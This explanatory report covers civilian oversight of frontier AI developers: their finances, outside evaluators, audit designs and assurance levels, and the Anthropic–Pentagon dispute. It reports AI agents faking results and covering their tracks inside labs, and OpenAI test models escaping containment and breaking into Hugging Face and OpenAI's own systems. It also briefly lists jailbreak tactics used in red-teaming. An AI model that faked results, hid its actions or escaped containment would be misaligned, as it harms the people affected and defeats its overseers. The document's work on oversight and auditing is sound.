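# Civilian oversight of AI developers with commercial stakes: audit designs and resistance

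## AI developers, what they earn from deployment, and who checks them now

Civilian oversight of AI developers means that people who work outside the companies and answer to the public can obtain information from the companies, judge their conduct and impose binding requirements on them. A few companies build the most capable AI systems and earn money by selling access to them, and their own computers hold much of the information an overseer would need. Until recently, outsiders examined these systems almost entirely by invitation. In 2025 and 2026, several American states passed laws on oversight, the White House reached a voluntary agreement with six companies, and the first outside evaluators began working inside AI laboratories.

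### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A model is a program made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a piece of code. US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, instead counts general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The two tests can give different results, because a company could match the leaders with too little computation to meet the legal threshold, or use computation wastefully and exceed the threshold with a mediocre model.

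The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nvidia often appears beside them in agreements with the government, though its main business is the chips the others use to train their models. Lists differ on which of Musk's companies they include. According to CNA (2026), the White House's account of a December 2026 meeting has his rocket company, SpaceX, in the place xAI held in September.

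### From training to release

The developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it gets a little better at predicting each next fragment. In a second round of training, the developer rewards the model for useful answers, for finishing tasks such as fixing a program, and for refusing certain requests.

During and after this work, the staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Some test ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Others test tendencies, such as whether it admits to having failed at a task when a false report of success would score better. The conditions of a test matter as much as the score. OpenAI (2026), for instance, estimates the most its models could do in a cyberattack by testing them without the filters that guard its public products. The result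 is useful for judging danger but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will encounter.

Developers use evaluations to apply their safety frameworks, which are published rules for identifying dangerous capabilities and responding to them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Developers usually name a few kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons, set a level of ability in each that would cause concern, and list the precautions they must take once a model reaches that level. They write these rules, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has reached the level.

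AI developers often use a finished or nearly finished model inside the company first. In this internal deployment, staff and automated systems use the model, sometimes long before its public release and sometimes with no plan to release it. The practice is now central to how these companies operate. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Such a model may have access to the company's software, computers and credentials without anyone outside knowing that it exists. Because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well as products on sale. Some evidence supports this concern. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit research organisation, published a study of AI agents (models that take actions on a computer over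 many steps) at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents show that such conduct occurs at several companies, but the study counts only known cases and gives no rate.

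Release, or external deployment, comes last. The developer offers the model to the public through its own applications. Other businesses can connect their software to the model and pay the developer for each use.

### What deployment earns

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their income from deployment, through subscriptions, usage fees and, at OpenAI, a new advertising business.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to a company filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Business customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026).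 The company still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to computing power bought at short notice and at high prices. Revenue growth also slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced sales by about $600 million.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company does not expect revenue to stay at that pace, and the payments are spread over many years, but the plan works only if sales keep growing. Customers can also easily reduce much of their spending, because they pay largely for what they use and have few long-term contracts. Anthropic itself pointed out this mismatch between its commitments and its revenue to investors, according to Outlook Business'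 *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026).

OpenAI is in a similar position, but its recent sales have been weaker. It ended November 2026 with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly estimate based on recent use, so the figure is a projection rather than money received over a year. This allows only a rough comparison with Anthropic, but four quarters like Anthropic's latest would come to about $68 billion. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.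 Advertising in ChatGPT, which began this year, has reached an annualized $3 billion.

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising on older products, so they could survive a bad year for their AI models far more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Public investors now also have a stake in AI developers. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The sale raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares the banks had an option to buy, making it the largest listing on record, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026). SpaceX, which listed in June, held the previous record of $85.7 billion. OpenAI has indicated that it may list in 2027, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion.

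A stock market listing brings some scrutiny, and many of the figures above are public only because securities law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares. But investors gain little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders hold, through a single special share, 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against its stated public purpose, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is an unusual check on management, but it is still an internal one, because the trustees hold no public office and answer to no electorate.

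### The outside checkers

Most outside assessment of AI models relies on public information and on products that anyone can use, Brundage and colleagues found. When a developer does open its doors further, it generally does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The organisations that do this work are small in number and quite unlike one another:

- METR measures how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, including dangerous ones, and has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and Amazon.
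- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a body within the British government, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, among them long cyberattacks with many steps.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, is the American government's testing centre and works with developers on a voluntary footing.
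- Commercial assurance firms sell checks to companies: UL Solutions comes from product-safety testing, and the AI Underwriting Company joins standards for AI systems to insurance.

Only the two government bodies answer to the public, through elected politicians. The rest answer to their boards, funders or clients. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more auditing, has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and both commercial firms, so its case comes in part from people who might do the audits. They signed as individuals, and their interest in the work does not make their argument wrong.

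Demand for outside evaluation is rising. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with evaluators, but also notes doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the field can be.

### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' skill at cyberattacks, but no one had told them to attack a real company. One of them was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruder, and had made the break-in public the week before, without knowing whose models were responsible. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a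 short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before anyone understood what they were doing, and that they also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. The incident changed the debate because the harm came from a test inside a laboratory, which checks on released products would miss, and because outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for the facts. Executives elsewhere in the industry pressed the company for a fuller account, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI later let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate on terms that it set. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for mandatory reporting of such incidents. The White House accord followed ten weeks after the disclosure.

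### Sequence of events

- July 2023: The Biden administration announces the first voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.
- July 2024: Apple joins the 15 companies that made those commitments in 2023, the White House (2024) announces.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, its law on transparency in frontier AI, which takes effect in January 2026.
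- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, with effect from January 1, 2027.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers.
- July 21, 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI promise more work with outside evaluators.
- September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports; President Trump describes it as "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
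- December 3, 2026: The administration's AI task force meets the signatories and sets dates for carrying out the accord, which CNA lists.
- December 31, 2026: Deadline for each company to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- January 31, 2027: Deadline for minimum internal standards, and the target date for an independent committee of each board to review compliance.

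## What civilian oversight of a private company means

The term "civilian oversight" comes from arrangements in which people out of uniform supervise people in uniform, such as ministers over generals or a city board over its police. The supervised body has force or expertise that the public lacks, and the public wants people who answer to it to have the last word. An engineer at Anthropic is a civilian in the ordinary sense, but a civilian overseer of Anthropic has to come from outside the company and answer to the public.

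### Three powers and who holds them

Civilian oversight consists of three powers. The overseer can obtain documents, test results, access to systems and answers from staff without the company's permission. It can judge the company's conduct against a standard that the company cannot rewrite at will. It can also order a change, stop a release or impose a penalty, and the company must comply or win an appeal.

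A single office rarely has the power to inspect a company, judge it independently and force it to change. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and forms its own view of them, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. A court can bind a company but relies mostly on what the parties present. A system can work with these powers divided, so that a legislature writes the standard, a private auditor examines the company, and an attorney general sues over what the auditor finds. A private firm can therefore carry out part of civilian oversight if the law gives it access to the company and a public authority can act on its report. A firm that works at a developer's invitation is closer to a consultant.

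Government overseers answer to the public, some more directly than others. Voters can remove a governor, and a governor can usually remove the head of an agency. Nobody can dismiss a federal judge over an unpopular ruling, but judges give their reasons in public, higher courts can reverse them, and legislators can change the law they apply. An oversight body that only the company can appoint, replace or stop paying has no such link to the public, however honest its members are.

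### Arrangements that resemble it

In self-regulation, a company holds all three powers over itself, as developers now do under their safety frameworks. A promise to the government, such as the September 2026 accord, changes little if nobody can enforce it.

A company's board, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can constrain managers, but no voter or public official can remove its members for a bad decision.

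Professional accreditation lets practitioners judge one another, as when physicians decide who may practise medicine. It comes close to civilian oversight when a state licensing board includes members of the public and can revoke licences. AI development has no equivalent, because nobody needs a licence to train a model.

State ownership gives a government control of a company but also a stake in its success, so someone else still has to check both the government and the company. Military officers could run an AI laboratory, much as the US Army ran the atomic bomb project, but they would work in secret and would also need civilian supervision.

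### Soldiers, police and atomic energy

The oldest precedent is civilian control of the armed forces. The US Constitution makes the elected president commander-in-chief and forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so generals must regularly ask elected politicians for money.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, formally modeled the relationship between civilians and the military in *Armed Servants* (2003). His model comes from economics, where a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job than the principal does. Civilians are the principals and soldiers the agents. Soldiers "work" when they do what the civilians want in the way the civilians want it, and "shirk" when they substitute their own preferences. A general who exaggerates the number of troops an intervention would need, hoping to talk the president out of it, is shirking even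 if he works all night on the estimate.

In a simplified version of the model, a soldier who disagrees with an order compares two quantities. Let *b* be what he gains by getting his own way, *d* the chance that civilians detect it, *r* the chance that they punish what they detect, and *c* what the punishment costs him. He works if

*d* × *r* × *c* > *b*.

Suppose that an officer gains 10 (*b*) from shirking and loses 50 (*c*) if punished. To deter him, the chance of detection (*d*) times the chance that a detected violation is punished (*r*) must exceed one in five. If civilians detect nine violations in ten but punish only one in ten of those, the product is 0.09 and he shirks. Close monitoring therefore does little if punishment is unlikely. Feaver used similar reasoning to explain friction in the 1990s, when civilians were watching the American military closely but the two sides wanted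 different things and officers had less reason to expect punishment.

The principal-agent model fits an AI company in several respects. The developer knows far more about its models than any official does, it may want different things from the public, and monitoring it takes time and money. But the state hires, pays and promotes its soldiers, who swear to obey lawful orders and can be court-martialed. A developer has its own owners, customers besides the government, and constitutional rights against the government, and it may do whatever the law does not forbid. Legislators therefore have to create the principal-agent relationship by statute, and it extends only as far as the statute provides.

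The second precedent is civilian review of police in American cities. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints against officers and can subpoena evidence, but the police commissioner, who runs the force, has the final say on discipline. In Oakland, California, voters created a commission in 2016 with power over the police chief's job, and in 2020 the commission and the mayor dismissed the chief. The two bodies differ greatly in their power to make binding decisions. Police forces, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, and officers have long argued that outsiders cannot judge their work. The complaint process transfers less well to AI, because it usually starts with a person who knows that an officer wronged them. Someone harmed by a model may never find out, and a complaint would come too late to help with the worst harms.

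Atomic energy is the nearest precedent in subject matter because it was also a new and dangerous technology that few people understood. After the Second World War, an early bill in Congress would have given military officers a large role in running the laboratories and factories that made the bomb, and many of the scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and on January 1, 1947, the Army handed the enterprise over to the Atomic Energy Commission. The president chose its five civilian members, subject to Senate confirmation.

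The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission control of nuclear technology that the government already owned, and the government a near-monopoly on fissionable material. AI developers built their technology with private money and sell it to the public, so an equivalent transfer would mean expropriation or an enormous purchase. The commission's later history is more useful for AI because it shows that a fully civilian body can still have a stake in what it oversees. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and the commission then both promoted the new industry and regulated its safety. Critics thought it usually put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

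### The case for subordinating a private developer

The precedents show how civilians have supervised other institutions, but they do not establish that a private AI company should accept the same treatment. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. A frontier developer's decisions impose serious risks on people who have not agreed to bear them.
2. Those who make such decisions should answer to the people who bear the risks.
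3. Markets and company boards do not make them answer.
4. A civilian body can.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's testing. Public inspectors already oversee airlines and chemical plants, which also endanger strangers, so sceptics who cite those industries strengthen the case for oversight. Sceptics can also object that the catastrophes people fear from AI have not happened, but developers list help with biological weapons among the dangers in their own safety frameworks, which makes it hard for them to call the risk imaginary. The size of the risk is still disputed, and it affects how heavy the oversight should be.

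The second premise draws on an old democratic idea, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose marriage to one woman, and her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote. His example refutes the broad version of the idea but not a narrower one, that people should have a say in decisions that could cost them something already theirs. The rejected suitors had no claim to what they lost, unlike a person harmed by a pathogen or a cyberattack. A harder problem is that people everywhere bear the risks from American models, but American officials answer only to Americans.

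Customers leave companies whose products fail, but they mostly react to harm they suffer themselves and have less reason to care about harm to strangers. Some developers accept losses for the sake of their principles, as Anthropic did in its quarrel with the Pentagon, described below, but a founder can change those principles. Boards can also fail as a check. OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal control of the company and no duty to maximise profit when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within days. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the episode shows that a board's legal authority may have little effect when staff and investors side against it.

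The fourth premise is the weakest. Officials may lack the knowledge to judge a model, they may be slow, and they may come to serve the industry, as critics said the Atomic Energy Commission did. But agencies can hire experts, and Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that technical knowledge does not qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but the public should decide whether that chance is worth taking. Neither point shows that a particular agency will do the job well. The premise holds for a body with the right powers and some distance from the industry, and few such bodies exist for AI.

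If all four premises hold, they justify public authority over a developer's decisions that put outsiders at serious risk, but not over its prices, opinions or choice of customers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a hard case for the definition because it resembles a court, but Meta created it. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it took its first cases in 2020. Meta wrote the board's charter and put $130 million into a trust to fund it. The company also picked the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members.

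Meta's Oversight Board has shown independence by overturning the company's decision in four of its first five rulings. Under the charter, Meta must restore or remove an individual post as the board directs, unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on policy, which Meta must answer but need not accept. Its power to obtain information is also limited. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, the company declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily.

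The board can issue judgments, bind Meta on individual posts and obtain what Meta agrees to hand over. The public has no part in choosing or removing its members. The trust usefully protects members from the company's displeasure. Judges have similar protection, but public officials appoint them and legislators can change the law they apply. Meta wrote the board's powers and had no obligation to grant any. By the definition used here, the board is a form of self-regulation with unusually independent judges. An AI company could set up a similar panel to rule on releases, and the panel might do good work, but it would also lack public control.

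### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The second hard case reverses the roles. Elected and appointed officials tried to bind a developer, and the developer refused. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used it under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

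On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats undercut each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

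Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed that his company had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. He objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was largely about who would decide how Claude could be used.

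On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. His department later formally designated the company under two laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

#### Two courts, two answers

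On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped the point after the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

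The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its use, so hostile intent was not required. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They were concerned that a developer can build refusals into a model through training, without needing a hidden switch. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority saw a risk even if Anthropic had no access after installation.

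That concern is reasonable in principle, but the evidence that it applied to Claude is weaker. Government users had run into refusals, but in the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly in California, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a built-in refusal.

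Both rulings on the designations could stand because the statutes differ, but the findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The Washington majority relied on the fact that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safeguards for years, yet the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted only when talks collapsed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this timeline at length. The timeline shows that Anthropic's refusal triggered the action, but it does not explain why the punishment reached so far beyond the contract, which was much of what Judge Lin had before her.

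Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to counter sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's injunction, now permanent, still blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic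 PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, and it was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### Resistance or a lawful refusal

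There is a serious case for calling this resistance. Hegseth and Trump are the civilians in civilian control of the military. Congress decides which weapons and forms of surveillance are lawful, and a contractor that adds its own prohibitions replaces that decision with the judgment of unelected executives. If a general refused lawful orders on the same grounds, Feaver's model would class the refusal as shirking, and Feaver holds that civilians have a right to be wrong. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with the administration, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a military that depends on a supplier's model cannot plan if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

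Unlike a soldier, Anthropic was free to refuse. No law obliged it to sell Claude for every purpose, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic stated its terms openly, and the Pentagon had worked under them before. The Pentagon wanted a product with fewer limits on its use. It did not ask how Anthropic manages the dangers of its models or tell the company to reduce a risk to the public, which is the kind of oversight the four premises support.

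On these facts, Anthropic's refusal was a supplier's lawful choice. The company would have been resisting civilian oversight if it had disobeyed a valid order under the Defense Production Act, or if it had signed the Pentagon's terms and then secretly trained Claude to break them. The government never issued such an order, and neither court found secret training. The department could reasonably respond by buying elsewhere, but a ban on the company's unrelated business with military contractors was a penalty for breaking a rule that no legislature had made.

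The dispute also shows why it matters which part of a government does the overseeing. The Pentagon is a large customer for these models, and the administration wants the United States to win what its 2025 AI plan called a race. Both give officials reasons to prefer fewer restrictions and faster releases. Some officials also work closely with Anthropic's rivals. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology that works under Emil Michael, and named as a co-leader Elon Musk, whose company develops frontier models. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's closed meetings and that a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. The suit is unresolved, and nothing in it shows that Musk influenced the treatment of Anthropic,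 which came seven months before the panel existed.

Officials whose departments buy a developer's models can still answer to voters, so they meet the formal definition of civilian overseers. But they are poorly placed to judge the developer's safety because they have a conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress broke it up and gave regulation to an agency with no responsibility for promotion. The equivalent for AI would be to give the power to judge a model's dangers to an agency that doesn't buy it.

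## What an audit is and how much it can establish

Audits are the main proposal for giving an agency evidence about the dangers of AI models without taking a developer's word. In an audit, outsiders use nonpublic information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues include both evaluation and verification in their definition. Evaluation includes measuring how often a model refuses a request. Verification means checking whether a particular statement is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model.

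### Kinds of check

Several other checks resemble an audit but establish less, or something different. Suppose a developer says of a new model, "this model's safeguards block help with biological weapons." The safeguards would usually include training that makes the model likely to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

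In an evaluation, a tester asks the model a set of dangerous questions and counts the refusals. If the model refuses 990 out of 1,000, the tester knows its refusal rate for those questions, in that wording and with those settings. A biology expert would still have to read the other ten answers to judge whether they would help anyone build a weapon.

Red-teaming is testing by people who act as attackers. They might present a harmful request as fiction, translate it into another language or split it into harmless-looking parts. One attack that reliably gets through refutes the developer's claim that its safeguards block such requests. If every attack fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled the attackers were, and Brundage and colleagues note that skill makes a large difference.

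Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers already hold certificates for information security. A customer can learn something from such a certificate about how the company protects its data, but nothing about pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the field lacks technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so the claim about biological weapons would be hard to certify at present.

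An inspector is usually an official with a legal right to enter a site and look around, sometimes without notice. An inspector could confirm that the classifiers were running on the company's servers on the day of the visit, but it would take a tester to find out how much the classifiers catch.

In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Suppose the framework requires outside biologists to spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards before release. The reviewer would check that the biologists put in the hours and that managers did not ignore a bad result and release the model anyway. The reviewer would not judge whether 200 hours is enough. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, weighs better compliance and greater public confidence against the cost, the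 risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation.

Internal audit is an office that examines a company's controls and reports directly to its board, so that the managers under examination cannot suppress the results. Publicly listed companies and banks commonly have one. Its staff should have unrestricted access to company information, which few outsiders get. They might discover, for instance, that engineers had switched off the classifiers for one large customer. They would report this to the board, which could decide to do nothing, and the public would not know.

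An outside auditor can combine most of these methods. To check the claim about biological weapons, the auditor might rerun some of the developer's tests, hire people to attack the model, compare the model under test with the one on sale, and ask staff whether there are other versions without the safeguards.

### What developers and evaluators expect of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions for outside assessors, including confirmation and robustness. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They might ask whether its questions about laboratory procedure cover the steps that experts consider hardest in making a biological weapon, or only test general microbiology. They might also rerun the tests, which can expose scoring errors or a model whose answers change with slight rewording. In robustness, assessors apply methods of their own choosing,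 including attacks on the safeguards.

The third, supplementation, means giving the developer expertise or extra staff, as when a company without virologists hires some to write a test. This may well improve the company's safety work, but it doesn't check the company's claims. A developer that reports "third-party testing" could mean any of the three, and readers can only tell which if the developer describes the work. The Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look.

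Evaluators have written their own standard through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Speakers from METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio were on the programme for the Forum's public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard, AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", dates from December 2025. It covers the conditions under which evaluators work and does not set scores that a model must reach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites it in connection with developers limiting what evaluators can see and demanding results in very little time.

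An evaluator who had three days and an ordinary customer's access could honestly report finding no way around the biological safeguards, but that would be weak evidence that none exists. The same result would be more informative if the evaluator had more time and greater access. AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluators' work, but it has no legal force, so a developer can decline to meet them.

### Four levels of assurance

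Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor examines directly rather than takes on trust. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

#### AAL-1: limited assurance

An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) and can turn the classifiers on and off. For the claim about biological weapons, the auditor would learn what the model can do without the classifiers and how much the classifiers stop. The company also supplies an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model.

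The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. After a few weeks of testing, the auditor can report having found no serious problem in the system, but cannot rule out dangerous abilities that only more sophisticated testing would draw out, or other models that the company never mentioned. In some other fields, this much work would not qualify as an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of this kind costs $300,000 to $600,000, and cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples.

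#### AAL-2: moderate assurance

An AAL-2 audit lasts months and extends to the company's practices. The auditor sees samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, past incidents and the full safety case (the company's structured argument that a system is safe enough). The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's tests and uses statistical signatures to check that the model under examination is the one customers use.

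An audit at this level should expose carelessness, selective reporting of favourable test results, and gaps between written policy and what staff do. The auditor might conclude that the company's biological tests gave the same results when repeated, and that managers followed their own release rules. These conclusions still assume that the parts the auditor sampled are typical of the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. The estimated cost is $1 million or more. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected this level to be achievable by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors first agreed on test methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

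#### AAL-3: high assurance

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. Auditors can see the models' weights and relevant internal messages, and automated monitoring alerts them when a system changes. They could therefore conclude that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size had taken place. That conclusion would still depend on the monitoring equipment and the hardware supply chain being trustworthy, and on at least one competent auditor being honest.

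AAL-3 is not yet feasible, partly because auditors would need a complete and trustworthy record of what the company's chips have been doing. Such a record is technically difficult to produce, and auditors can't simply rely on the company's own records because the company could falsify them. Auditors would also need to study a model's internals without any risk of leaking them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a protected environment for this, but only with small systems outside normal production. AAL-3 also requires accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the auditee, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports, and these institutional arrangements are not yet in place.

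#### AAL-4: very high assurance

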